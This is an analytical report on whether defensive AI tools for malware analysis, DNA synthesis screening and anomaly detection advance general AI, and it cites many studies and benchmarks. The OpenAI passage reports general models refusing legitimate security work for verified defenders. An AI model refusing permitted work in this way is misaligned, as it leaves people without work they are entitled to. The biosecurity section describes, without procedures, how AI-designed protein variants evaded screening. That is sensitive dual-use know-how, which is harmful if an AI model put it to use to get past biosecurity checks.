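Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a prototype that automates the whole process. Ordinary software first identifies the file's type and structure, then maps the paths execution can take through the code. A language model works through the important functions, calling decompilers and other tools, and adds each finding to a log of evidence. A separate validator checks the claims in the final report against this log and statements from human experts. In one example,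 the language model wrongly described a function as an attempt to block analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

In a first test on Windows drivers, the system caught 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify. The system caught only 26% of the malware in that test, though 89% of its alarms were correct and it flagged 4% of the harmless files.

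Those figures imply that slightly more than half of the difficult files were malicious. On a hospital network where one file in a thousand is malicious, a 4% false-alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every malicious file. Project Ire therefore makes more sense as a second stage for files that cheaper tools can't classify. Microsoft planned to use it inside Defender, its antivirus product. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports several cases in which the system disagreed with a human expert and was right.

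Microsoft doesn't name the language models behind Project Ire or describe any new training of them. If it only used models it already had, the project relies heavily on general AI but produced no new model weights that could advance it. The project's logs might be more useful to developers of general AI, since they resemble an expert analyst's working notes.

But it might be difficult to turn those logs into effective training. Microsoft points out that no program can check whether a malware verdict is right, so experts have to judge. A developer could instead reward the model for matching known labels, but a guess between "malicious" and "harmless" is often correct, so the model would also earn many rewards for bad reasoning.

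OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company fine-tuned from its general model GPT-5.4. The new version refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help vetted users reverse engineer programs without the source code. OpenAI says the fine-tuning adds capabilities, but the announcement gives no scores from before and after it, so the size of any gain, in security or elsewhere, is unknown.

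OpenAI was clearer about the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it says it trained the first preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in ability. For example, the general model refused to attack a live test server even for a verified defender, while the Cyber model carried out the attack. OpenAI restricts access to the Cyber model because it is more permissive.

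For most defensive work, including malware analysis, OpenAI recommends the general model with fewer restrictions. It also expects future general models to overtake today's best purpose-built ones quickly. If that is right, a defender who wants better explanations of malware will mostly have to wait for general AI to improve.

### Accuracy and cost on the same files

None of these developers published a test of a boosted-tree detector and a language model on the same ordinary files. Project Ire's second test comes closest. It used files that Microsoft's other tools had failed to classify, and Project Ire found about a quarter of the malware among them. But the test cannot show which approach is better overall, because it left out the files that those cheaper tools could classify, and Project Ire might miss many of the malicious ones.

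The difference in computation is easier to estimate. After extracting a file's features, the EMBER2024 detector makes at most 500 × 63 = 31,500 yes-or-no comparisons. A language model does roughly two calculations per weight for every token it reads, so one with 8 billion weights would need about 65 trillion calculations to read 4,096 tokens. A decompiled program can be much longer than that. Project Ire uses its language model repeatedly on each file, although Microsoft gives no price. Defender protects more than a billion devices a month, so reading every file this way would be extremely expensive.

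The two kinds of tool therefore suit different jobs. Tree-based classifiers can screen huge numbers of files, but they cannot explain their verdicts in any detail and are weakest on malware built to evade detection. A language model can explain an unfamiliar program, but it costs much more to run and its explanations include some invented or unsupported claims. A model trained from scratch is a practical choice if the trustees want to fund screening, but for explanation they would probably have to rely on a general model.

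### How many security tools have a general base

The security language models that Cisco's two reports describe are mostly fine-tuned general models. WhiteRabbitNeo and Primus came from Llama, SecurityLLM and Lily from Mistral, and Google's SecGemini from Gemini. But these are all language models, which would be very expensive to train from scratch just for security, so they provide almost no evidence about detectors made from decision trees.

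Both of Cisco's reports also say that task-specific tools dominate the field, but this is weak evidence for the opposite view. Neither report gives a count, and "task-specific" describes what a tool does rather than how it was built, so the category could include any number of fine-tuned language models.

Any count would depend heavily on the unit. Counting published models would give great weight to projects such as 0-ASWIN-0's *CyberGPT Qwen3 4B*, another LoRA adaptation of the same Qwen base, which had 38 downloads in a month. Counting companies would make general models look widespread, because a company would count even if it used one only to write reports. Cisco has its own security model and also says it uses GPT-5.5 to investigate incidents, and the security company SentinelOne describes a similar use. Both statements appear in OpenAI's announcement, and neither concerns the first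 scan of a file. If the unit were files scanned, detectors that need little compute would probably account for nearly all of them.

I would not accept "mostly" on this evidence, except for tools that read or write text. Joyce and colleagues note that the products on VirusTotal use a mixture of known signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning, but this does not show how many of the machine-learning models derive, directly or indirectly, from a general model. It is also unclear how often security companies use general models to label their training data, as Cisco did for its filter, or whether analysts' corrections ever reach the companies that make the base models.

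## Protein screening tools: how they are built and what they add

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a company as text, and the company will make the DNA and post it. The laboratory no longer has to extract the gene from an organism. Most customers want DNA for ordinary work, such as developing vaccines, but somebody could also order the genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) warns that a buyer could use such DNA to create a pathogen without ever having a live sample. Researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at a cost of more than $10 per letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026).

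In 2010 the US government recommended that companies check both the DNA sequence ordered and the customer (Diggans and Leproust, 2019, *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*). Several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a shared screening protocol. Members follow it voluntarily, and Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that they account for 80% of the DNA synthesized worldwide.

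In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full time on improving these checks. If Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are right about neglected applications, a grant for this work could achieve more than a grant for another malware classifier.

### Matching an order against known sequences

Cells read DNA's four-letter code three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Screening software therefore compares both the ordered DNA and its protein translation with a database of sequences of concern, mostly from controlled pathogens and toxins. It flags the order for review if the similarity exceeds a set threshold (*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic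 acid technology*, 2026).

Many tools use a best-match rule. They compare the order with a large collection of known sequences, harmless ones included, and flag it if the closest relative is a controlled one. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, list several ways to make the comparison. The software can line up two sequences and count the agreements, look for short stretches that match exactly, or use a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile of a whole family of related sequences. For each position in the family, the profile records how often each amino acid appears. Leaving aside missing or extra letters, a new sequence gets a score of roughly:

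score = sum over positions of log₂(frequency in the family ÷ frequency in proteins generally)

Suppose 80% of the family has a certain amino acid at some position, and that amino acid makes up 5% of the amino acids in proteins generally. A sequence with that amino acid there gains log₂(80/5) = 4 points. A sequence with a different amino acid there, one that is just as common generally but appears at that position in only 1% of the family, loses about 2.3 points. Developers estimate these frequencies from examples, so a profile is a simple form of machine learning, but it contains only statistics about one protein family.

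### How much machine learning the current tools use

The best-documented tool, SecureDNA, does no machine learning at the moment it screens an order. It cuts the order into short overlapping windows, so 1,000 letters give 971 windows of 30 letters, and looks each one up in a table. Baum and colleagues build the table in advance from three sets:

table = (windows from controlled sequences ∪ predicted variants) − windows found in harmless sequences

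The variants are up to 10 million altered versions of controlled windows that the developers predict would still work in a protein. Neither the company nor the database has to reveal its sequences to the other. The company first turns each window into a scrambled code using separate servers that hold pieces of a secret key. Identical windows always give identical codes, so comparing the codes finds matches without revealing the order.

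Baum and colleagues ran the system on past orders for more than 150,000 pieces of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. About 96% had no match, and the system would have refused 0.27%. Thirty of the refusals were false alarms, roughly one in 5,000 orders, and all involved viral strains missing from the public databases. The system raised no false alarms over known harmless sequences because the developers had already removed every window that occurs in one. It also missed none of the controlled sequences in the orders. However, the test does not show how well the system would detect redesigned proteins, since it used only past orders.

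Exact lookup needs so little computing power that a small DNA printer on a laboratory bench can run the company's side of the system on a $50 computer. The main inventions are in cryptography and have no obvious use to a language-model developer. The developers use prediction only to choose the variants, and Baum and colleagues say any suitable method will do. A later version could use a large protein model for this step, and a trustee who inspected only the screening software would see no sign of it.

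The Common Mechanism is another free tool. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a group organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the World Economic Forum proposed it in 2020, and a new organisation called IBBIS has run it since 2024. Abel and colleagues count it among tools that combine several matching methods. The software is open source (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026), so the trustees could pay an expert to check exactly what it uses.

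Other tools make more use of machine learning. SeqScreen uses ensemble learning, which combines the outputs of several models, to assign harmful functions to sequences. Abel and colleagues also cite a signature-matching method that Wyschogrod and colleagues adapted in 2022 from malware detection. That method spread beyond the project that produced it, but it went from one defensive field to another.

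Even with a better algorithm, someone must still decide what counts as dangerous. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening Regulatory and Guidance Documentation* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) tested UltraSEQ, a tool from the research organisation Battelle. The number of flags rose 4.5-fold when the test also flagged sequences of concern from outside the official list of controlled agents. A grant for screening might therefore go mostly towards agreeing definitions and maintaining databases, neither of which affects general AI.

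### Tests with AI-designed proteins

Matching works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a test of this weakness in *Science*. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they used AI design tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but let many variants through. After the developers updated their software, it missed about 3% of the variants. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) describes the update as quick but imperfect.

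The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so some of the variants that escaped detection might not have worked. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience also told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. This is reassuring, but it leaves developers with almost no real attacks to learn from, whereas malware researchers can collect millions of examples.

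Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then gave the updated tools a harder test, with only short pieces of each variant to examine. They used 5,505 variants of harmful proteins and 1,036 sequences for harmless ones, and scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

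TP is the number of harmful sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it clears, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. With 100 sequences of each kind, a tool that classified 90 of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75 of each correctly would score 0.5.

Two of the four tools remained reliable on pieces as short as 50 letters, although US guidance at the time asked for detection only from 200 letters. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Scores for 50-letter pieces still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Wittmann and colleagues used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged when given the whole sequence, so the experiment tested whether short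 pieces hide variants that the tools could otherwise detect. It provides little evidence about the variants that escaped in 2025.

Updated matching therefore seems adequate against the design tools now in wide use. Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins suggesting that these tools struggle to make a protein that works and differs enough to escape detection. They expect this protection to weaken as protein design improves, and they want a replacement ready before that happens.

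### From matching to predicting function

The replacement would estimate what a protein does, whatever its sequence looks like. Two proteins with very different sequences can fold into similar shapes and act on the same target in a cell, so one may be as harmful as the other even when a sequence comparison doesn't match them. False alarms are also common, because a dangerous microbe has many harmless genes and a tool that checks only where a sequence comes from may flag them all.

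There are 20⁷⁵ possible chains of 75 amino acids, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost none of them would do anything useful. Abel and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that fewer than one random sequence in 100 billion can perform even a simple binding task. A working protein has to fold into a stable or suitably flexible shape, with the right amino acids in the right places. Abel and colleagues think the constraints that make working proteins rare also leave patterns that a model can learn.

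Screening also needs much less than a full account of a protein. Abel and colleagues propose small specialist models that each detect one harmful function, starting with well-understood toxins. Each model would classify a protein in one of three ways: it almost certainly lacks the function, it probably has it, or the evidence is too weak to rule it out. In the last two cases, an expert would review the order. Developers would train each model on proteins known to have the function and on a varied set known to lack it.

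Such a classifier would easily pass the narrowness test. But running hundreds of narrow classifiers could produce too many false alarms, because each would add its own. Abel and colleagues suggest instead combining models that predict different properties of a protein, and later building more general ones, perhaps even a simulated cell that could show whether a new protein would disrupt it. A grant for a single toxin classifier might therefore be the first step in a programme to build much broader models of biology.

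That programme is at an early stage. Abel and colleagues say some current tools already include elements of function prediction, such as SecureDNA's variants, but Wittmann and colleagues report that no tool that screens directly by function is ready for routine use. One obstacle is missing experimental data, which better general reasoning would not supply. Most laboratory measurements cover natural proteins or their close relatives, in a few well-studied organisms, and favour functions that are easy to measure.

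### Protein language models

The specialist models would probably build on protein language models, which are domain foundation models trained on large collections of protein sequences, much as language models are trained on text. The best-known family is ESM. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested versions with 8 million to 15 billion weights.

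During training, the developers hide some of the amino acids in a chain, and the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 possibilities. The hidden amino acids provide the answers, so nobody has to label the sequences. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. A model that assigned equal probabilities would have a loss of about 3.0, while one that assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.6 would have a loss of about 0.5. To achieve a low loss, the model has to learn regularities in how proteins evolve. For example, two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once the protein has folded, so a change in one usually goes with a change in the other.

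For each position in a chain, the trained model computes a list of numbers called an embedding. The ESM-2 model with 650 million weights uses 1,280 numbers per position, so a protein of 300 amino acids gives a table of 384,000 numbers. Developers usually average the table over all the positions, which leaves 1,280 numbers for the whole protein. A simple classifier can then compute a score from them:

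F = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀x₁₂₈₀

Here each x is one of the averaged numbers. The formula that the EMBER detector uses for files turns F into the probability that the protein has the harmful function. Training on toxins sets only the 1,280 values of w and the one value of b. The underlying protein model has about 500,000 times as many weights, and this training changes none of them.

Vieira and colleagues used a similar method to test whether larger models predict better. They used 36 sets of laboratory measurements, mostly of how small changes affect a protein, and 12 properties calculated from a varied collection of proteins. Larger models did slightly better overall. On the laboratory measurements, however, a version of ESM-2 with 150 million weights slightly beat one with 3 billion. Newer models called ESM C, including one with 300 million weights, beat the 15-billion-weight ESM-2.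 Vieira and colleagues attribute this mainly to better training.

Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned ESM-2 models of five sizes on 31 of the laboratory datasets. Fine-tuning gave better predictions than training a simple model on fixed embeddings, but the benefit of size again levelled off at around 650 million weights. One likely reason is that most laboratory datasets are too small to make use of a bigger model's longer embeddings. *AutoPeptideML* (2024) reports no link between size and performance among models of up to 650 million weights when predicting the activity of peptides (short chains of amino acids). Vieira and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings, except for predicting a protein's structure.

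None of these experiments tested whether a model could detect hazardous proteins. Vieira and colleagues also found that predictions for viral proteins were among the worst, perhaps because the proteins were long or because the training data included too few of them. That matters for screening because the proteins that viruses use to enter cells come second on Abel and colleagues' list of targets, after toxins. Still, a team building a toxin classifier could reasonably start from an existing medium-sized model, so the trustees would not need to pay for a larger one.

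### General over proteins but not beyond them

A toxin classifier built on ESM is narrow in its use and its own training data, but ESM is a foundation model. ESM is general only over proteins. It can help predict a protein's stability, shape or the effect of a mutation, but it cannot read an English sentence, plan a task or write a program. A trustee who refused to fund anything built on a foundation model would have to reject the classifier, which would be a mistake if the aim is to avoid advancing general AI.

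The classifier's weights would be of little use to a general developer. If the team leaves ESM unchanged, it adds only about 1,300 numbers for recognising one kind of toxin. If it fine-tunes ESM, it gets a protein model that is better at recognising toxins. Chiang and Lee's small experiment with protein data gives some reason to think this would not help with language.

Methods are harder to dismiss as a contribution to general AI, but most of the methods used in protein tools came from general AI. *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2023) attributes progress on protein function to progress in language modelling. Hidden-word prediction, the Transformer and the expectation that bigger models would be better all came from research on text. StripedHyena 2, the architecture behind the genome model Evo 2, shows that methods can also move from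 biology to general AI. Training a new protein foundation model therefore deserves more scrutiny than training a classifier on an existing one, because its developers have more reason to look for a faster architecture or a better training method.

A general model trained on the project's data would learn about toxins, but Hendrycks does not count that kind of specialised knowledge as general capability. So building on a domain foundation model does not by itself advance general AI.

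Funding protein screening tools may advance protein design, which is a different danger from advancing general AI capability. Vieira and colleagues list designing new proteins among the uses of protein language models, and other models are built specifically to generate them. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026), such models could help people create new toxins, but could also help detect dangerous agents or develop treatments for influenza. A classifier that recognises harmful proteins also carries some of this risk, since somebody might use its scores to search for them, much as Urbina and colleagues did with a toxicity predictor.

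Data on which changes leave a toxin working could itself be dangerous, so Abel and colleagues want developers to start with toxins that scientists have already described in detail. For riskier targets, developers would work on the data in secure institutions, trusted DNA companies would receive the trained models, and everyone else would use screening as an online service. A company could then check its orders without seeing the training data. These precautions would make misuse harder, but they have almost no bearing on general AI.

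### General language models in screening

The distinction between domain models and general ones matters less if screening tools start to use both, but there is little sign of this so far in sequence screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* (May 2026) has 21 authors, from organisations including screening companies, DNA manufacturers, Microsoft and US government laboratories. The methods it lists for predicting function include structure prediction, binding prediction and searches through protein embeddings, and none is a general language model. The long-term plans it describes also rely on biological foundation models. This is good evidence of what screening specialists intend to use, but weaker evidence about protein research as a whole, where teams may be trying other combinations.

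Language models are better suited to checking the customer, because that requires reading about an institution and judging whether the stated purpose of an order makes sense. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* examines the use of AI to assist with these checks and identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening. A DNA company that used an unmodified commercial model for this would depend on general AI but contribute little to it, like the hospital that uses such a model to sort its alerts.

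General models could enter function prediction in less visible ways. A team might use one to extract protein functions from scientific papers, then train a small classifier on the resulting labels, as Cisco did with its filter for security documents. The classifier would still work only on proteins. A team might also connect a protein model to a general language model so that the system could explain in words why it flagged a sequence. Experts who review flagged orders would probably welcome such explanations, just as malware analysts want more than a probability.

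The connected system would no longer be a domain model, and the trustees would have to ask the same questions about it as about a fine-tuned malware analyst. If the team trained only the connection between the two models, general capability probably wouldn't change much. If it used reinforcement learning to make the language model reason at length about proteins, some of the improvement might carry over to other scientific subjects, as sometimes happens with training on mathematics. Screening gives a team little reason to go that far. A DNA company mainly needs to know whether it can safely fill the order, and a small classifier on top of a protein model can determine that without generating text.

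## Anomaly detectors: how they are built and what they add

An anomaly detector usually learns only what is normal, whereas a malware classifier learns from examples of both malicious and harmless files. The detector then scores each new observation by how far it departs from normal. It can flag an attack or a disease that nobody has seen before, but it also flags unusual events that are harmless. Most of the detectors in this section work on time series, which are measurements recorded over time, such as the traffic on a server or the pressure in a water pipe.

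### From a measurement to an alarm

Suppose a detector watches one hospital computer. Every minute it records how much data the computer received and how much it sent, each as a number of standard deviations above the usual level. The two normally rise and fall together. A statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which normal data vary most, then describes each observation using only those directions. Here a single direction is enough, and it replaces both numbers with their average:

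rebuilt = (received + sent) ÷ 2

score = √[(received − rebuilt)² + (sent − rebuilt)²]

In a busy minute the computer might receive 3.0 and send 2.8. Both rebuilt values are 2.9, so the score is only 0.14. In another minute it receives the usual amount, 0, but sends 3.0, perhaps because somebody is copying patient records to an outside server. Both rebuilt values are 1.5 and the score is 2.1, so a threshold of 2 would raise an alarm. A cruder detector that measured the plain distance from normal would score the busy minute 4.1 and the suspicious one 3.0, wrongly ranking the busy minute as more unusual. PCA does better because it has learned how the two numbers are related, which is the only thing it has learned.

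As with malware, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. A hospital with 700 computers produces about a million of these minutes a day. If 10 of them belong to an attack, a detector that catches 9 and flags 0.1% of normal minutes will give staff 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If 4.5% of the minutes were abnormal, a rate typical of researchers' test data, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

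A better score can't remove all the false alarms, because some harmless events really are unusual. If the hospital moves its nightly backup to the afternoon, the detector should flag the change, and somebody who knows about the backup then has to dismiss the alarm. A general language model that reads the maintenance log might help with that, much as it might sort security alerts, but that is a different job from the detector's.

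### Simple statistics against large models

The most thorough comparison of detectors is TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos (2024) introduced in *The Elephant in the Room*. They gathered public time series, removed those with flaws or unreliable labels, and kept 1,070 series from 40 datasets. They then compared 40 detection methods, tuning each on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

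Liu and Paparrizos had good reason to distrust earlier results, because many papers counted a long abnormal stretch as fully detected if the detector flagged any single moment in it. Under that rule, random scores ranked 26th in a comparison with 32 real detectors. Liu and Paparrizos preferred a measure called VUS-PR, which resembles the average precision used for malware detectors but makes some allowance for alarms that come slightly early or late. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

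| Detector | Type | Series with one measurement | Series with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Statistical | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| CNN | Small neural network | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Time-series foundation model | 0.39 | not tested |
| MOMENT, unchanged | Time-series foundation model | 0.38 | not tested |
| TimesFM | Time-series foundation model | 0.30 | not tested |
| OFA | Adapted language model (GPT-2) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
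| AnomalyTransformer | Specialised Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

PCA had the best average on series that track one measurement, where it compares short windows of the series instead of single points in time. On series that track several measurements, it tied with the best neural networks. MOMENT came close, but its developers had trained it partly on anomaly-detection datasets, which may have included some of the test series. OFA, the only method built on a language model, came 25th of 32 on series that track one measurement.

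No detector did well on every dataset. PCA scored 0.03 on the SED dataset, where another statistical method scored 0.89. On data from Yahoo, TimesFM scored 0.81 and PCA 0.14. According to *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), the anomalies in the Yahoo data last 2.5 time steps on average, and very short anomalies suit forecasting models such as TimesFM. These models predict the next value from recent ones and use the squared error as the anomaly score. They do worse on long anomalies, which Liu and Paparrizos attribute mostly to the short stretch of history the models use. Once a fault has filled that stretch, the model may predict that the faulty values will continue.

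The scores are also low in absolute terms, with no method above 0.10 on the credit-card data. Detectors could improve a lot, but the benchmark gives little reason to think that the improvement would come from more general models.

### Newer tests

Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of detector depends on the data. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) cites several surveys that found no detector suited to every case. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested TimesFM, without further training, on sensor data from a water-treatment plant. One version used TimesFM to forecast each sensor separately and treated large errors as anomalies. The other applied standard outlier detectors to TimesFM's internal numbers. Neither version performed as well as established methods. Forecasting each sensor separately leaves out how the sensors'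 readings change together, which is the kind of information PCA used to detect the suspicious minute at the hospital.

The best recent result for a foundation model comes from one trained specifically for detection. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents TimeRCD, which came first in 38 of 64 comparisons with other foundation models. It also came first in 35 comparisons with detectors that, unlike TimeRCD, had been trained on the target data. TimeRCD's developers ran these tests themselves, and they also report that a very simple baseline, which tracks how much recent values fluctuate, remained competitive on several datasets.

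All of these time-series models are domain foundation models. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts them with language models, which can take on entirely different tasks. A time-series model can handle series from new fields, but not new kinds of problem. The trustees therefore have no more reason to reject a detector built on one than to reject a toxin classifier built on a protein model.

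Some teams build detectors that depend on general models. *VETime* (2026) describes two methods that draw a time series as a chart and show it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Neither method trains the model further.

### Removing the language model

A tool can also be built on a general model and gain nothing from it. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, which covers forecasting rather than anomaly detection. They took three forecasting systems, two built on GPT-2 and one on LLaMA, and made three versions of each. One version removed the language model, another replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with one small Transformer block. They kept the rest of each system and retrained it.

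They compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, giving 26 comparisons for each system. One of the modified versions beat the LLaMA system in all 26. The modified versions beat the two GPT-2 systems in 22 and 19.

The win counts exaggerate the case against language models, because each original was compared with three modified versions. If all four were equally good, a modified version would come first about three-quarters of the time, or in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The result for one GPT-2 system is therefore what chance would produce. But even a tie shows that the language model wasn't worth including. With LLaMA, the forecaster had 6.6 billion weights and took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, while the modified versions averaged about 245,000 weights and took about two minutes.

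Tan and colleagues also tested whether what GPT-2 had learned from text helped with forecasting. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained the forecaster on time series as usual. In 16 comparisons of four versions, the version with random weights did best eight times and the original did best three times. The differences were mostly tiny, so I would conclude only that learning from text gave no clear advantage.

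A later survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that a removal experiment is misleading if the researchers also change how the system prepares its data, because they are then testing a different system. Tan and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by leaving the rest of the system unchanged. But their results cover only three systems, built on language models that are now old, and don't apply to tasks that involve reading text alongside the numbers.

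The closest evidence from detection is OFA's poor result on TSB-AD, since OFA is one of the two GPT-2 systems in the forecasting study. Liu and Paparrizos found that OFA performs worse than simpler methods, but they tested only the complete detector, so they did not show how much GPT-2 contributes. A researcher could measure this by removing GPT-2 from OFA and running the benchmark again.

A tool derived from a general model does not necessarily advance general AI, or improve when general AI does. An applicant who wants to build a detector on a language model should be able to show the trustees that it performs better than a version without one. If it doesn't, the grant would pay for unnecessary computation, and some of that money might go to a general AI company.

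### A large model for pathogen monitoring

METAGENE-1 (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger narrow tool, intended to help find dangerous microbes in sewage. It has 7 billion weights, and its developers trained it from scratch on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a group that monitors sewage for new pathogens, and its partners collected the samples over six months, mostly in California and Missouri. Standard software could not identify 41% of the sequences.

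The model learns to predict the next token in a sequence, where a token is a short run of genetic letters. For a sequence of n tokens, the anomaly score is the average loss:

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Liu and colleagues tried this on 5,000 wastewater sequences, 5,000 human ones, 5,000 from mice and 5,000 random ones. Wastewater sequences had an average score of 1.24, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% for each correct token. The human sequences averaged 5.22, or about 0.5% per token, and the others scored higher still. A threshold of 3 separated wastewater from each of the other groups well, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and 1 is perfect.)

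This was a much easier task than finding a new pathogen. The wastewater sequences came from the model's own training data, and half of the sequences in each comparison were anomalies. Results with mouse DNA are also weak evidence that the model could detect a new virus, which may closely resemble viruses already present in the sewage. The developers call the work an early study that shows feasibility.

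They also fine-tuned the model to predict whether a sequence came from a human pathogen, using 1,600 labelled examples for each of four tests. Its average Matthews correlation was 0.93, against 0.88 for the best other model. But they had labelled a sequence as a pathogen only if existing software matched it to a known human virus, so these tests don't show that the model can find unknown viruses either.

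Liu and colleagues warn that models of this kind, especially larger ones, could help people design dangerous genetic sequences. They judged the risk from METAGENE-1 to be minimal and released its weights. The model was trained mainly on fragments of 100 to 300 letters and can process at most 512 tokens at once, which makes it poorly suited to designing long sequences. Liu and colleagues promise to evaluate future versions before releasing them, and want others to do the same with larger models.

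The project's effect on general AI looks small despite the size of the model. METAGENE-1 accepts only genetic sequences, and its developers say that models like it have no significant reasoning ability of their own. They copied the architecture of Llama 2, a general language model, so that they could use existing software for such models. Evo 2's developers instead designed a new architecture and offered it to people who build language models. The main novelty in METAGENE-1 is the wastewater data, which would teach a general model about little other than microbes. METAGENE-1 therefore gives a trustee worried about general AI less reason for concern than some much smaller models, such as the Hrrformer.

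### Whether research still leaves the model alone

Hendrycks argued in 2022 that detection research largely avoids advancing general capabilities as a side effect, because most of it only extracts better scores from a fixed model. The argument holds for work of that kind. Only the scoring formula could spread from it, and a developer of general AI has little use for a better measure of how unusual an input is.

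He also considered research that changes a model's internal representations to make anomalies easier to spot. He thought those methods were not very useful for making models more capable in general, but he gave no measurements. Some methods clearly improve both detection and general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pretraining and self-supervised learning, which includes training a model to predict hidden words, among the general methods that have improved monitoring as well as accuracy. A team that invented a better pretraining method to improve its detector might therefore advance general AI by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika do think detection can improve without advancing general AI, and they support this with a plot of detection against image accuracy.

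Plenty of current work still fits the 2022 description. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adds a component to ten time-series foundation models to improve their detection without changing the models' own weights. The methods that show charts to GPT-4o also use a fixed model, as does METAGENE-1's threshold on the loss. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether a detector should cut a series into separate or overlapping windows when calculating scores.

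But other teams now train new models for anomaly detection. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) proposes a new type of autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. MOMENT is a foundation model trained for several time-series tasks, including detection, and TimeRCD is one trained for detection alone. These projects don't use a fixed model, so the argument that nothing has changed doesn't apply to them. I don't know of a count that shows whether they are still a minority.

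Most anomaly detectors probably do little to advance general AI, for a different reason from the one Hendrycks gave. Their weights are useful only for time series, and many of their methods came from language models. Any risk of advancing general AI comes mainly from new architectures and training methods, as it did with malware and proteins.

The position would change if developers began training general models to explain anomalies. *Tiny but Trusted* already uses vision-language models to reason about time series. Using reinforcement learning to train such a model to reason at length about charts might also make it better at reading charts in science or finance. The finished tool would still only flag anomalies, and TSB-AD would not reveal the broader improvement because it scores only detection.

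## Measuring the effect instead of asking whether the tool is narrow

Detecting a side effect on general capability requires testing the model on something other than its defensive task. Hendrycks and Mazeika did this for anomaly detection by plotting image-recognition models, with one point per model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on ImageNet, which stands in for general capability, and the vertical axis shows how well the model separates anomalies from normal images.

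The usual measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Researchers draw this curve by trying every alarm threshold and plotting the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If a detector gives three anomalies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two normal images scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

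The points on the plot lie around a rising line. Hendrycks got his figure of about 88% for a perfectly accurate model by extending that line. No model has reached 100% accuracy, and the line might bend before that point, so 88% is only a rough guide.

A made-up line that ends at the same place shows how to read such a plot:

expected AUROC = 88 − 0.4 × (100 − accuracy)

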